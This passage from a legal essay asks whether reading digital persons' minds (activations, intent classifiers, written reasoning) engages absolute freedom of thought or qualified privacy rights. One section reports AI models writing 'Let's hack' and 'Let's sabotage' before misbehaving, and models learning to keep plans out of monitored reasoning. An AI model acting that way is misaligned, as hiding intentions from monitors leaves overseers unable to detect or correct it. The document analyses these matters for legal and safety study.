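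He proposes to keep calling the right absolute but change what the word means. Courts would presume that every interference with a mind is illegitimate unless the state proved, in the specific case, that interests of comparable importance should prevail. Because the state could rebut this presumption, the right could safely cover a very wide range of mental life, including emotions and unconscious thoughts.

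Ligthart's exception requires harm that is both serious *and* imminent, while Rollnert-Liern's list of factors mentions harm to others that is imminent *or* serious. Rollnert-Liern may not have intended the difference, but a government's lawyers would certainly notice it. It could matter a great deal to the authority, because only Rollnert-Liern's wording would cover a plot to kill 100,000 people in two years' time, which is serious but not imminent.

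An absolute right with exceptions looks like a qualified right. Rollnert-Liern quotes another scholar, Roberts, who thinks that calling the right to hold beliefs "absolute" under the European Convention is a rhetorical way of stressing its importance, since courts don't protect it in every circumstance. Rollnert-Liern answers that the word still has a practical effect, because it leads judges to read the right broadly and the reasons for interfering narrowly, and that dropping the word would make it easier for them to allow interference.

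This may well be true of judges, but it doesn't answer the objection. Under Article 17 the government already has to justify each interference, so the presumption only makes an existing burden heavier. Suppose the authority can't rebut the presumption when each plotter has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. It could try again when the chance rose to 10%, and again at 50%. If a high enough figure would always rebut the presumption, the right is qualified. Ligthart has a better answer, because he admits making part of the right relative and keeps an essence that no figure can justify overriding.

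| Proposal | Never open to balancing | Could the authority search for a weapons plan? |
|---|---|---|
| German core | Highly personal feelings, reflections and conversations | Probably, under strict conditions, since planning a crime is outside the core |
| EU essence | General access to the content of communications | Perhaps in one suspect's mind, but not by reading everyone's |
| Ligthart's implied limitations | Punishment for thoughts, and the essence of the right | If the plan counts as a thought, only to prevent serious and imminent harm |
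| Rollnert-Liern's presumption | Nothing | Yes, if the government rebuts the presumption |

A privacy right with an absolute core and a freedom of thought with a few exceptions can have much the same structure. Under the Covenant, they would still differ in an emergency. If a state suspended Article 17, which protects privacy, a digital person's lawyers would have to argue that the core of the right survived. They would not need that argument for freedom of thought, because states cannot suspend Article 18.

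### Finding the core without reading it

The German core and Ligthart's essence both protect some mental content absolutely, but someone may have to read a mind to learn whether it contains such content. The Federal Constitutional Court faced this problem with conversations in 2004. It held that police may not intrude on the core to find out whether they would be intruding on it, but accepted that often nobody can classify a conversation until they have heard it. Police must therefore predict from outward signs what a conversation will contain. A conversation in an office is probably about business, and one between spouses at home is probably private. In the diary case, even the four judges who wanted to exclude the notes accepted that someone had to take a preliminary look at them.

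There are few outward signs of whether a digital person's thoughts are intimate, and the best one might be what it is doing at the time. The authority could run its classifier only on activations from periods when a digital person is using a DNA-design service, on the theory that thoughts during work are less likely to be intimate. But a digital person that has just lost a friend may grieve while it works.

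German police must stop listening when a conversation reaches the core, and they may have to listen live so that they can stop in time. Suppose an official applies the same rule to a full readout with 10,000 entries in random order, of which 200 are intimate and one describes a weapons plan. On average, the official will have to stop after about 50 entries, and the chance of finding the plan first is one in 201. An official who keeps reading after each intimate entry will find the plan, but will read about 100 intimate entries on the way.

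Stopping makes even less sense for the intent classifier, which processes a set of activations all at once. It wouldn't detect intimate content, because engineers trained it to detect something else. They could add a second program that detects such content and halts the scan, but that program would itself have to process the core.

The Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view of secret computer searches in 2016. It said that spy software offers only "full access or no access at all", so most of the protection has to come after the police have collected the data. The police must first use any available technology to isolate highly personal content, which they may not look at. If the technology can't isolate it, they may still search the computer, but an independent body should remove anything belonging to the core before they see the results.

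This method suits digital minds better than stopping does. Suppose a program removes 95% of the intimate entries from each readout, leaving ten per readout for independent reviewers to find. If the authority read out only the 115 or so minds that the classifier flagged after a check of usage records, the reviewers would see about 1,150 intimate entries instead of 23,000, and the authority would see only those that the reviewers missed. If it read out all 10 million minds, the reviewers would see 100 million intimate entries.

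However, the reviewers would still be reading thoughts on the state's behalf. The German judges can tolerate this because they don't treat every unintended intrusion as a violation, but the state may never target the core or use what it finds there. Freedom of thought is stricter if obtaining a thought is already an interference, because then it doesn't matter which official obtains it. The government would have a better argument if a program discarded intimate content before anyone saw it, but a court would still have to accept that processing a thought isn't the same as obtaining it.

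Screening might not make the full readout lawful even under German privacy law. The Federal Constitutional Court regards surveillance as incompatible with human dignity if it lasts a long time and covers almost everything a person does, so that it could form the basis of a personality profile. A complete account of someone's beliefs and plans would be such a profile, and the authority could produce it in a single inspection. The reviewers could avoid this problem by releasing only the entries about weapons, but then the authority would not get a full readout.

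The intent classifier is already a kind of screening program, since officials learn only whether it has flagged somebody. German law would still probably not allow a scan of all 10 million digital persons, because secret computer searches may target only people whom specific facts connect with a danger. Within a smaller group of suspects, the classifier would have to make the distinction that divided the judges in 1989. A digital person that fears its own violent impulses and discusses them with a therapist may have activations much like a plotter's. The later German rulings place those fears inside the core and a specific plan outside it.

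Some of the classifier's false flags would probably come from digital persons like this, and a flag could harm them most because it might deter them from seeking help. An independent reviewer should therefore check every flag and pass it on only if the evidence points to a specific act. The authority will want to skip the reviewer in urgent cases, and the 2016 ruling lets legislators allow investigators to act at short notice when a danger is immediate. A statute on mind inspection should define those cases narrowly, because an authority that looks for weapons of mass killing could describe almost any flag as urgent.

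## Whether calling thoughts data removes absolute protection

The proposals for cores and exceptions all accept that at least some thoughts deserve more protection than ordinary information. A government that found even this too restrictive could argue that a digital mind contains nothing but data:

1. A digital mind's states are stored data.
2. Privacy law governs data.
3. Privacy law allows proportionate access.

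It would conclude that the authority may read any digital mind when this is proportionate, and that freedom of thought doesn't come into it.

### The missing premise

The first premise is true of every thought a digital person has. A prayer, a grudge and a weapons plan are all numbers in a computer's memory. If being data were enough to remove one of them from the protection of Article 18, it would remove all of them, and the right to freedom of thought would protect none of a digital person's thoughts.

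The argument would also justify much more than reading. Data lawyers use the word "processing" for almost anything one can do with data. In *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies* (2025), Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's independent expert on privacy, defines it as any activity that uses personal data. Editing a stored belief fits that definition. If privacy law alone decided what the authority could do with a digital person's states, the authority could rewrite that person's political views whenever doing so was proportionate. People who are tempted to use the argument to justify inspection are unlikely to accept this consequence.

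The government misuses the second premise. Privacy law does govern data, but the government's argument requires that no other law does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, puts information about people's religious and philosophical beliefs in a special category of personal data. It would be strange to conclude that a belief loses the protection of freedom of religion when somebody types it into a database. The government's conclusion follows only if nothing can be both data and a thought, which it hasn't shown. Without that premise, the authority's scan has to satisfy both articles, since rights under the Covenant apply cumulatively.

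The same reasoning looks plainly wrong when applied to humans. Human thought is electrical and chemical activity in tissue, and medical law governs tissue and sometimes allows doctors to intervene without consent. These facts do not make human thought a purely medical matter.

According to the National Law Review, California amended its consumer privacy act in 2024 to make clear that personal information can exist in physical formats, such as paper and vinyl records, as well as digital ones. A photograph of someone is personal information whether it is on paper or on a disk. By the same logic, a thought should be a thought whether it is in neurons or in computer memory.

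The government could make a better argument by distinguishing thinking from a record of thinking. When the police read a human's diary, the thought stays in the writer's head. Similarly, the government could say that it reads only copies of activations, while the digital person goes on thinking undisturbed. But unlike a diary, which contains what its writer chose to put there, a copy of someone's activations contains whatever was in their mind, so reading it reveals the thought just as well as reading the original would.

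### How lawmakers classify mental content

Legislators and UN bodies have called brain recordings "data" for several years, so the government could argue that its position is settled practice. But most of their work concerns devices that record human brains, and it supports the government's argument less than the word "data" suggests.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "neural data" to the sensitive data that the state's privacy act protects. It defines neural data as information that comes from measuring someone's central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. The act is a consumer protection statute that sets rules for organisations that handle consumers' data. The bill adds privacy protection and doesn't mention freedom of thought.

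The legislators gave reasons for the change that favour the digital persons. They found that collecting neural data "always involves involuntary disclosure of information", because users can't choose what a device picks up and may not know how much others can decode from the data. Ligthart and colleagues give the same lack of control as a reason for absolute protection. A government that cites Colorado's label would have to explain why the legislators' reasons don't count.

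The act is also not entirely clear about which neural data it covers. It places neural data within "biological data", which it defines by whether the data is used to identify people. A company might therefore argue that the act does not cover a recording used only to detect a customer's mood, although the act says without qualification that biological data includes neural data.

Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) reports that California's governor signed a law following Colorado's in September 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a definition of neural data much like Colorado's, with an exception for anything "inferred from nonneural information". A headset reading that shows someone is afraid is therefore neural data, but the same conclusion drawn by a program from the person's typing is not. Like Colorado's law, California's adds to consumers' privacy without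 replacing anything in Article 18.

Neither law would give much protection to a digital person, who has no nervous system to measure. A government might argue that activations are therefore ordinary data, with less protection than a human's brain waves. Legislators who wanted equal treatment would have to define the protected data by what it reveals instead of where it comes from.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to specially protect brain activity and "the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who helped initiate the reform, then sued Emotiv, an American company that sells a headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino describe the dispute in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. Emotiv kept Girardi's recordings on its own servers, and he couldn't export them without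 paying for a better account. It also kept users' brain data for research after they closed their accounts. Emotiv answered that Girardi had agreed to its terms, and that the research data were "statistical" because it had anonymised them, so Chile's law on personal information didn't cover them.

In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it held from Girardi's use of the headset. Like the government, Emotiv had tried to classify the recordings as something subject to weaker rules. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the court found violations of Girardi's physical and mental integrity as well as his privacy. Neither right is freedom of thought, so the case doesn't test the absolute rule. But the court applied a second right, alongside privacy, to information that everyone agreed to call data,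 which counts against the government's argument.

The judgment clearly covers stored recordings, but Stanford Law School points out that it doesn't settle how the law should treat scores and profiles that software produces from them. The intent classifier's flag for dangerous plans is this kind of output. The constitution's reference to derived information seems broad enough to cover the flag, but Chile's legislators were still considering a bill with detailed rules in April 2026.

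Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues think that data-protection law is inadequate for brain recordings, partly because it focuses on separate items of data rather than what someone can infer from them. They also quote the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States and defines neurodata as highly sensitive personal data because they reveal a person's inner mental activity. The Committee ties the protection of this "internal forum" to human dignity. On this definition, information about the forum internum is personal data, and that is a reason to protect it more.

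Brian Nougrères's report to the UN Human Rights Council, A/HRC/58/58, is the most useful of these documents for the government. It lays the foundations for a model law on brain data, explicitly from a privacy perspective, and classifies all such data as "highly sensitive personal data". It mentions freedom of thought only in restating her earlier proposal that nobody should use neurodata to manipulate or alter a person's freedom of thought. A government could infer that changing thoughts falls under Article 18 and reading them falls under Article 17. She has since encouraged this interpretation by warning about violations of "privacy in one's own thoughts and decision-making", as quoted by the legal news service JURIST in *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns*.

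This inference is weak. Brian Nougrères's job is to report on privacy, so her silence about another right doesn't mean she found that it doesn't apply. Shaheed, whose job did cover freedom of thought, had already listed the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts as the first attribute of that right. Brian Nougrères also says that nobody may collect or process neurodata without the person's prior, free, informed and specific consent, and she makes no exception for preventing crime. If the government adopted her rules along with her classification, it couldn't scan anyone without permission. So her principles add to freedom of thought in law, though they could replace it in practice if states enacted a model law on privacy and considered the matter settled.

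UNESCO has been more explicit that both rights matter. Its 194 member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the Recommendation isn't legally binding but might influence later legislation, and it lists proportionality, freedom of thought and privacy as separate principles. In a presentation on the *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025), Dafna Feinholz, the UNESCO official responsible, also listed "Autonomy and Freedom of Thought" and the protection of neural data as separate principles, out of nine. She told UN News (2025) that the issue was "about freedom of thought, agency and mental privacy".

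A government could still cite the recommendation to defend the authority's scan. The Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO summarise it as calling for explicit opt-in "or a legal basis" before anyone collects neural data or other data that reveal mental states. A statute authorising the scan would be a legal basis. Their summary also mentions preventing "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states", which resembles Article 17 and implies that some surveillance of mental states is neither arbitrary nor unlawful. But Inside Privacy describes the freedom-of-thought principle as a right to choose whether to be subject to neurotechnology at all. A legal basis for processing data doesn't show that the state has respected that principle.

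In *Think Again* (2025), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) treats mental privacy as an area where freedom of thought and the right to privacy overlap, and asks when it needs absolute protection and when the ordinary right to privacy is enough. ODIHR doesn't give a complete answer, and it leaves surveillance outside the scope of its brief. But in discussing police and security uses of brain data, it says that revealing unexpressed thoughts without consent "runs counter to the essence of freedom of thought". ODIHR sees the overlap with privacy as a reason to define freedom of thought more clearly.

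### Thinking done on devices

Humans already do some of their thinking outside their heads, and states treat the results as data. Psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones objects to this in *The state can read your mind* (2026). According to the magazine's introduction to his essay, the law treats people's notes, searches and chatbot conversations "as data the state can demand, not thought it must leave alone". In the essay, he argues that lawyers wrongly imagine thought as happening silently inside one person's skull. His view resembles the theory Shaheed describes about diaries and search histories, but he also includes unsent emails and exchanges with AI systems, and says that writing something down is sometimes the thinking itself.

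McCarthy-Jones also sees a threat in the law itself. He told Nautilus, in the interview *Who Controls Your Thoughts*, that a very narrow legal definition of freedom of thought could leave a lot of thought unprotected from new technology. The legal scholar Mala Chatterjee also supports broader protection. In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* (2026), she argues that some objects extend their owners' minds, and that taking information from these objects without authorisation is a "cognitive invasion", comparable to compelled speech or self-incrimination, and more than a breach of privacy. An earlier essay in Aeon suggested treating the data on people's phones like the information in their heads.

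The same premise can also support the opposite conclusion. Police in many countries may search a phone with a judge's approval. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, then the law already allows searches of minds, and perhaps it should allow searches of the rest of the mind on the same terms. Someone who thinks judges are right to let police search phones for evidence of child abuse may prefer this conclusion to McCarthy-Jones's.

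Many people would object to absolute protection for everything people type while thinking, because it would block some fair requests for information. According to the magazine's introduction, Britain's technology secretary had to hand over his ChatGPT conversations in 2025 after a journalist made a freedom-of-information request. Citizens have a fair claim to know how a minister uses AI in his official work.

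McCarthy-Jones wants to extend protection from the brain to the devices people use, such as phones. A digital person's beliefs and plans are on a device from the start, and it has no brain for the law to protect instead. A court could therefore reject this extension for people's devices and still hold that a digital person's activations are its thoughts, because they have the same function as the activity in a human brain.

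### Five more convincing labels

In court, the government's lawyers would probably use more specific labels than "data", and each of those labels is sometimes accurate.

People who call thoughts data might begin by describing activations as raw signals. An activation record is a long list of numbers that a person can't understand by looking at it. A hosting company that moves a digital person from one data centre to another has to copy all of these numbers, but it learns nothing about the person's thoughts by doing so, and "raw signals" is a fair description of what it handles.

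Calling copied activations data stops being fair when someone keeps the copies and has a decoder, or expects to get one. A letter in Hungarian is still a letter when nobody at the police station reads Hungarian, since they can hire a translator. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues compare brain recordings to tissue samples that hospitals collected before anyone could identify the donors. Scientists can now identify them, so the samples contain personal data that nobody obtained consent to collect. An archive of activations could likewise turn from unreadable numbers into a record of 10 million people's beliefs. A law that lets companies copy activations for technical reasons should therefore require them to delete the copies as soon as the job is done.

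Another label is metadata. The EU's judges have treated access to records of who contacted whom as less intrusive than access to the content of their messages. That line is reasonably clear for communications, but not inside a digital mind. Suppose the authority uses a sparse auto-encoder to log which concepts are active in a mind and when, but never decodes a whole sentence. An official could call the log metadata because it contains no propositions. But if it shows the concept of prayer active at dawn on 28 of the last 30 days, it has probably revealed the person's religion.

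Metadata from outside the mind can also reveal convictions. The Psychologist, a British magazine, cites research that inferred people's stances on various issues from their Facebook likes. "Metadata" is a fair label for totals, such as hours of processing or gigabytes of memory, but it is an evasion when the record shows what subjects a mind dwells on, or when officials collect it to work out what someone believes. UNESCO's approach is sensible because it covers data from outside the nervous system, such as eye movements, if someone can use them to infer mental states.

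Officials could also stress that only a machine processes the thoughts. Machine processing can't always violate a right, because a digital mind consists of it. The computer science concept of noninterference helps to separate the harmless cases. Roughly, a program keeps something secret if its visible outputs would be the same whatever the secret was. A program that checks a digital person's memory for hardware errors should pass this test, since its report doesn't depend on what the person believes.

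The intent classifier fails the test by design, because its output has to depend on whether the person has a dangerous plan. Saying that no human looked is therefore evasive, even if an official sees only a single word. That claim would be even more evasive if the program acted on its own result, for example by cutting off a digital person's access to DNA suppliers, because officials could then use people's thoughts against them without reading them. Whether a one-word output is serious enough to violate Article 18 still depends on the severity threshold.

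The fourth label relies on ownership. A company that hosts digital persons owns the hardware and keeps safety logs, which the state could ask for as it would any other business records. Some of these logs are ordinary business records, such as those of overheating, crashed processors and attempted break-ins. But the developers of current AI models also log chains of thought for safety reasons, and a host might do the same with digital persons. Owning a disk gives the company the right to sell it, but the information on it is still about the digital person, just as a brain scan is about the patient even though the hospital owns the scanner. Emotiv kept its recordings on its own servers under its own terms, and Chile's Supreme Court still made it delete them.

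A host could require every digital person to agree to full logging. Brian Nougrères would require consent to be free and specific, and would generally let people withdraw it. A digital person that would stop running if it refused has not consented freely. American courts long held that people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial, though the US Supreme Court limited this rule in 2018 for mobile phone location records. Even the older rule would fit digital persons badly, since they don't choose to give their thoughts to the company whose hardware they run on.

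Finally, the government could describe a written chain of thought as expression, but it would still have to justify reading the text under Article 17. Article 19 allows states to restrict expression, for example by banning incitement to violence, but it doesn't give them a general power to read what someone has written and shown to nobody.

The label "data" is accurate when a digital person sends its reasoning to somebody else. For everything else, the magazine's summary of McCarthy-Jones's essay proposes protecting text that is "genuinely exploratory and unfinished". This standard would be hard to apply, because officials would have to read the text to tell whether it was exploratory, and a weapons plan is also unfinished until someone carries it out. Whether the writer sent the text to anyone would be an easier test, since officials could often check this without reading the text. A copy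 made automatically by the host shouldn't count as sending.

That rule would also protect a human plotter's private notebook, which few courts would accept. Courts could limit the rule to text that the writer needs in order to think at all. This distinction is imperfect, but a digital person may be unable to solve hard problems without writing, whereas most humans can plan a crime without a notebook.

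### What the treaty's words mean

Even if a label is accurate under national law, it doesn't determine what "thought" means in the Covenant. Courts have dealt with this problem before, when governments gave punishments milder names.

*Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976) concerned five Dutch conscripts who had broken military rules. The Netherlands classified their offences as disciplinary, and the European Convention gives its full fair-trial guarantees only to people facing criminal charges. The European Court of Human Rights started with the Dutch classification but also considered the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible punishment. If the state's classification were decisive, any government could avoid the guarantees by reclassifying crimes as disciplinary offences. The Court treated three of the soldiers' cases as criminal because they had risked months in a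 disciplinary unit, but the two days of strict arrest that Engel faced were too short to make his case criminal.

The Court applied this scrutiny in one direction only. A state that calls a minor offence criminal gives the accused more protection, and the Court saw little need to interfere with that choice. Digital persons could ask for the same asymmetry. Judges should hold the state to a law declaring that activations are thoughts, but if the law calls them merely data, judges should look at what the activations reveal.

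The UN Human Rights Committee has taken a similar position. *Van Duzen v. Canada* (1982) was partly about whether losing parole counted as a "penalty". The Committee said that the Covenant's terms are "independent of any particular national system of law", so the word's meaning in Canadian law wasn't decisive. In *Fardon v. Australia* (2010), Queensland had kept a man in prison after he had served his sentence for sexual offences, because judges considered him dangerous. Queensland called the procedure civil, but he stayed in the same prison under the same regime, and the Committee treated this as a new term of imprisonment for which he had not had a proper criminal trial.

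A legislature can therefore define "data" however it likes for its own privacy statute without changing the scope of Article 18. But the Committee's own definition of "thought" could be narrow. If it decided that "thought" covers only weighty convictions, as Ligthart proposes, the digital persons would lose on the plan, though not because the government called their thoughts data.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can't use its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. If a court found that a full readout violated Article 18, the government couldn't defend the readout by saying that its data-protection act had authorised it. But this rule applies only once somebody has shown that the treaty forbids the inspection.

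Under Article 5(1), nobody may interpret the Covenant as giving a state the right to do anything aimed at limiting Covenant rights "to a greater extent than is provided for" in the Covenant. Article 18 provides for no limits on inner thought, so a state that renamed thoughts as data in order to apply the limits on privacy would be doing what Article 5(1) forbids. The government would reply that it isn't limiting freedom of thought, because data was never part of it. A critic can't use Article 5(1) to refute this without an independent account of what thought is. The provision is most useful against a government whose own papers show that it chose the label to avoid the absolute rule.

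The second paragraph stops a state from cutting back rights that its own law recognises on the pretext that the Covenant protects them less. If the constitution of a country like Chile protected information derived from a digital mind, the government couldn't weaken that protection by pointing out that the Covenant never mentions such information.

The government could also rely on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to take into account how states later apply a treaty, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. It could argue that the neural-data laws are practice of this kind, and that states now agree that mental content is data. This argument would currently fail because Colorado and California were protecting consumers, which is not evidence of how their legislators understood Article 18, and UNESCO's member states kept freedom of thought as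 a separate principle. The argument could become stronger if many states passed laws that authorised mind inspection on privacy grounds and nobody objected. Governments and campaigners who want to preserve the absolute rule therefore have a reason to object early.

### Two tests for a court

If the label doesn't decide the matter, a court needs another way to tell thoughts from other data. It could ask whether the same information would count as thought if it came from a human brain. This test follows from the assumption that digital persons have Article 18 rights on the same terms as humans, and it prevents the government from gaining an advantage merely because a mind runs on a computer. The test can also help the government. The overall energy use of a human brain reveals almost nothing about its owner's beliefs, so the energy use of a digital person's processors shouldn't count as thought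 either.

However, the test depends on the law on human brains, which isn't very clear. Bublitz and Ligthart would give different answers about a human's plan or memory, so they would disagree in the same way about a digital person's. Some information also has no obvious counterpart in a human brain for a court to compare it with. For example, a host might run two copies of a digital person for an hour and record where their reasoning diverged, which nobody can do to a human.

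The other test is whether someone wants the information because it reveals what a person thinks. Muñoz (2024) gives a good example in *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, though he uses it to argue for an absolute right and doesn't propose a test. A bus company might reasonably use a headset to check whether a driver is tired, but nothing would justify examining the same recordings to learn the driver's politics or religion. A rule based on what someone is looking for can separate these two uses, while a rule based on the type of data can't, because the data are identical.

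A court can apply this test without bringing back the purpose that the severity threshold leaves out, because it can separate *what* an inspector wants to know from *why*. If an authority wants to know whether a digital person has a plan so that it can save lives, only what it wants to know matters for the test. The result would be the same if the authority looked for the plan in order to sell it to a newspaper.

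A court should apply the test again whenever someone uses the information for a new purpose. For example, a host might save activations as a backup, and the authority might search them a year later.

Neither test is enough alone. Detectives routinely try to work out what suspects are thinking from purchases, journeys and witnesses. If an interest in suspects' intentions were enough to engage Article 18, the state could hardly investigate a murder. The comparison with a brain excludes most of these cases, because a receipt for laboratory equipment isn't a thought wherever investigators find it.

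Even together, the tests cover too much. Suppose a digital person writes to an accomplice that it will release a virus on Friday. The message meets the tests, since the same plan taken from a human brain would be a thought, at least on the broad reading, and the police want the message because it reveals the plan. But police may intercept a human's letter if they satisfy Article 17. The court therefore has to add a condition that the person hasn't already communicated the information, which fits the usual meaning of the forum internum.

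| Information and its use | A thought if it came from a human brain? | Wanted because it reveals what the person thinks? | Is Article 18 relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor temperature, to prevent overheating | No | No | No |
| Activations, copied for a backup that nobody decodes | Yes, once decoded | No | Not until someone decodes them or keeps them for decoding |
| Log of active concepts, to find religious believers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
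| Intent classifier's flag | Yes, if plans are thoughts | Yes | Yes, if plans are thoughts |
| Order for a virus's DNA | No | Partly | No |
| Message to an accomplice | Yes, if plans are thoughts | Yes | No, because the person has sent it |

A "yes" in the last column means that a court must consider freedom of thought, but the court would still have to decide whether the interference is serious enough to violate the right.

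The public law that Article 17 requires will have to state that the authority scans digital persons for plans to build weapons. The government then can't plausibly tell a court that it was only interested in data when it used the classifier.

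## Arguments for and against the privacy framing

Even if a government can't avoid the right to freedom of thought by relabelling thoughts, it may still argue that the right shouldn't be absolute. This argument matters most where the law is unsettled, for example if states write a new treaty for digital persons, or when a court that accepts a severity threshold has to decide how high to set it.

### Minds that act quickly and at scale

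The case for the privacy framing starts with how quickly digital minds might be able to do harm. A human who wants to build a weapon has to find helpers, buy equipment and learn techniques, usually over months, and the police could notice any of these steps. A digital person might copy itself a thousand times and do much of the same work in an afternoon, so the police may be too late if they wait for it to act before they investigate. A qualified right to privacy would let an authority inspect the digital person's mind for a plan earlier, if it had good enough reasons.

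AI developers already think this way about current models. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, value the chain of thought because it can reveal intentions that a model's answers conceal. In training, developers mostly reward a model's final answers rather than its reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. In tests, models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before misbehaving.

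Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they tend to do it on easier tasks too, though only out of a habit they could drop. The researchers think most of the worst harms would require long planning, but they call this an open question.

Both reasons look weaker now than they did in 2025. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measured tasks by how long they take a human and estimated the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning. That length has doubled roughly every year for six years and passed three minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The paper's median forecast was that it could exceed 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6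 for its predecessor. The institute tested only mathematics, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in *Think Fast*, but Astra may already have reached the level forecast for around 2030.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to inspect them. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers found in March 2026 that most leading models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning less than 10% of the time. In September, OpenAI reported rates of 61% for Astra and 16% for its predecessor on reasoning of moderate length. A model that can follow such instructions may also be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

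The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic has raised similar concerns and that Google DeepMind finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible. They want developers to publish five measures of how well monitoring works, and found that none of the three companies publishes all five. They also note that OpenAI released Astra despite reporting the decline in monitorability, so bad publicity may not be enough to stop the trend.

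Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. According to Fortune (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

All this supports the view that overseers need some access to a mind's reasoning, but it weakens the case for reading written reasoning, the mildest method. If plotters can keep their plans out of their written reasoning, an authority that reads everyone's text will mostly read the thoughts of the innocent. A court might then decide that the inspection is disproportionate because it is too unlikely to work. The authority would then ask to examine activations. Under the privacy framing, the government could use each more intrusive method in turn if it could show that the milder ones had failed.

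### Reasons, safeguards and remedies

Privacy law also gives people reasons for a search, judges who can refuse it and a way to correct errors, whereas an absolute right has no procedure for lawful reading. If governments will read digital minds whatever the law says, a public programme with judges and published error rates is much better than a secret one without them.

Police can already search homes with a warrant. McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, favours strong protection for thought, but he thinks it isn't immediately obvious that minds should be treated differently from homes, and imagines a judge granting a warrant for a mental search. He adds that most exceptions to mental privacy would make sense only if the state could justifiably punish people for what it found. This seems too strong, since an authority that discovered a plot could warn the intended victims without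 punishing anybody.

A defender of freedom of thought can accept nearly all these safeguards. The ban on torture, for example, is absolute, but states still inspect prisons, investigate complaints and compensate victims. Because rights under the Covenant apply cumulatively, digital persons also keep the protections of Article 17 for every inspection that Article 18 allows. The only safeguard they lose is the warrant procedure for inspections that Article 18 forbids, and they don't need it because no warrant could authorize those inspections.

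A more worrying objection is that judges will quietly narrow an absolute right when it becomes inconvenient. This objection also applies to a severity threshold. McCarthy-Jones gives an American example. A convicted sex offender who had finished his sentence drove to a park in Lafayette, Indiana, had sexual thoughts about the children there, and left without approaching any of them. When the city found out, it banned him from all its parks. Three appeal judges decided that the city had punished him for "pure thought" and overturned the ban. The full court then reheard the case and restored the ban, on the ground that the city had imposed it for his actions. Because the court treated the same events as conduct, it could uphold the ban without denying that thought is free.

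But the right to privacy can fail too, since some governments have run secret surveillance programmes despite it. An official who breaks an absolute rule at least can't claim that the circumstances justified doing so. Judges might be willing to enforce an absolute right against inspections as serious as a full readout, so the risk of narrowing is a better argument for limiting the right to those cases than for giving it up.

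### When the feared harm is catastrophic

The proportionality test works best when the harms on each side are roughly similar in size. As in the authority's search for plotters, a higher estimate of the danger can justify reading more innocent minds. If the possible catastrophe is large enough, even a barely credible estimate can justify it. Suppose the government claims a one-in-a-million chance that some digital person will kill all 8 billion humans, which amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. A judge can't show that the true chance is one in a billion, because nobody has data on an event that has never happened.

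Judges also share the public's fears. McCarthy-Jones quotes Lord Sumption, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, who said that judges must consider their society's values and that risk aversion has become one of the most powerful of these. After an attack is narrowly averted, few judges would want to be responsible for the next one.

Supporters of privacy can reply that a court should demand evidence instead of multiplying guesses. They can also apply the government's calculation to inspection itself. A system that can read 10 million minds would be extremely useful to a dictator, so it also carries a small chance of catastrophe, in this case permanent tyranny. This is a good reply, but the court would still have to compare two numbers that nobody can check, and the government will usually have secret intelligence about only one of them.

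An absolute rule spares judges this comparison, but its supporters should admit that sooner or later the authority might obey the rule and fail to stop an attack that a full readout would have revealed. The best argument for accepting this risk is that governments will overestimate dangers much more often than they face real ones of this size, and that they can still use other methods against the real ones.

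The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre goes further and argues for outright bans. She says privacy and data protection laws always lead to debate about balancing competing interests, whereas a practice that interferes with freedom of thought should be illegal in every setting. She also expects companies to find ways of influencing people with less and less personal data, so she thinks rules about data will not address the problem. She compares such practices to subliminal television advertising, which many countries banned without waiting to find out whether it worked.

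Alegre also relies on the precautionary principle. In the version McCarthy-Jones quotes from UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, people must act to avoid or reduce "morally unacceptable harm" that is plausible but uncertain. Alegre thinks technology that can interfere with freedom of thought clearly threatens such harm.

A ban on reading digital minds has the advantage of acting before anyone builds a decoder. Once a decoder exists for finding weapons plans, a later government needs only a change of policy to search for dissidents. The precautionary principle doesn't settle whether to impose a ban, though, because mass killing by a digital person is also a plausible but uncertain harm. Alegre is mainly concerned with practices such as emotional profiling and political microtargeting, where a ban costs companies and parties money, whereas a ban on searching for weapons plans might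 lead to deaths. Any ban should also cover only reading without consent, since a digital person might want an engineer to check its mind for damage.

### How being read changes thinking

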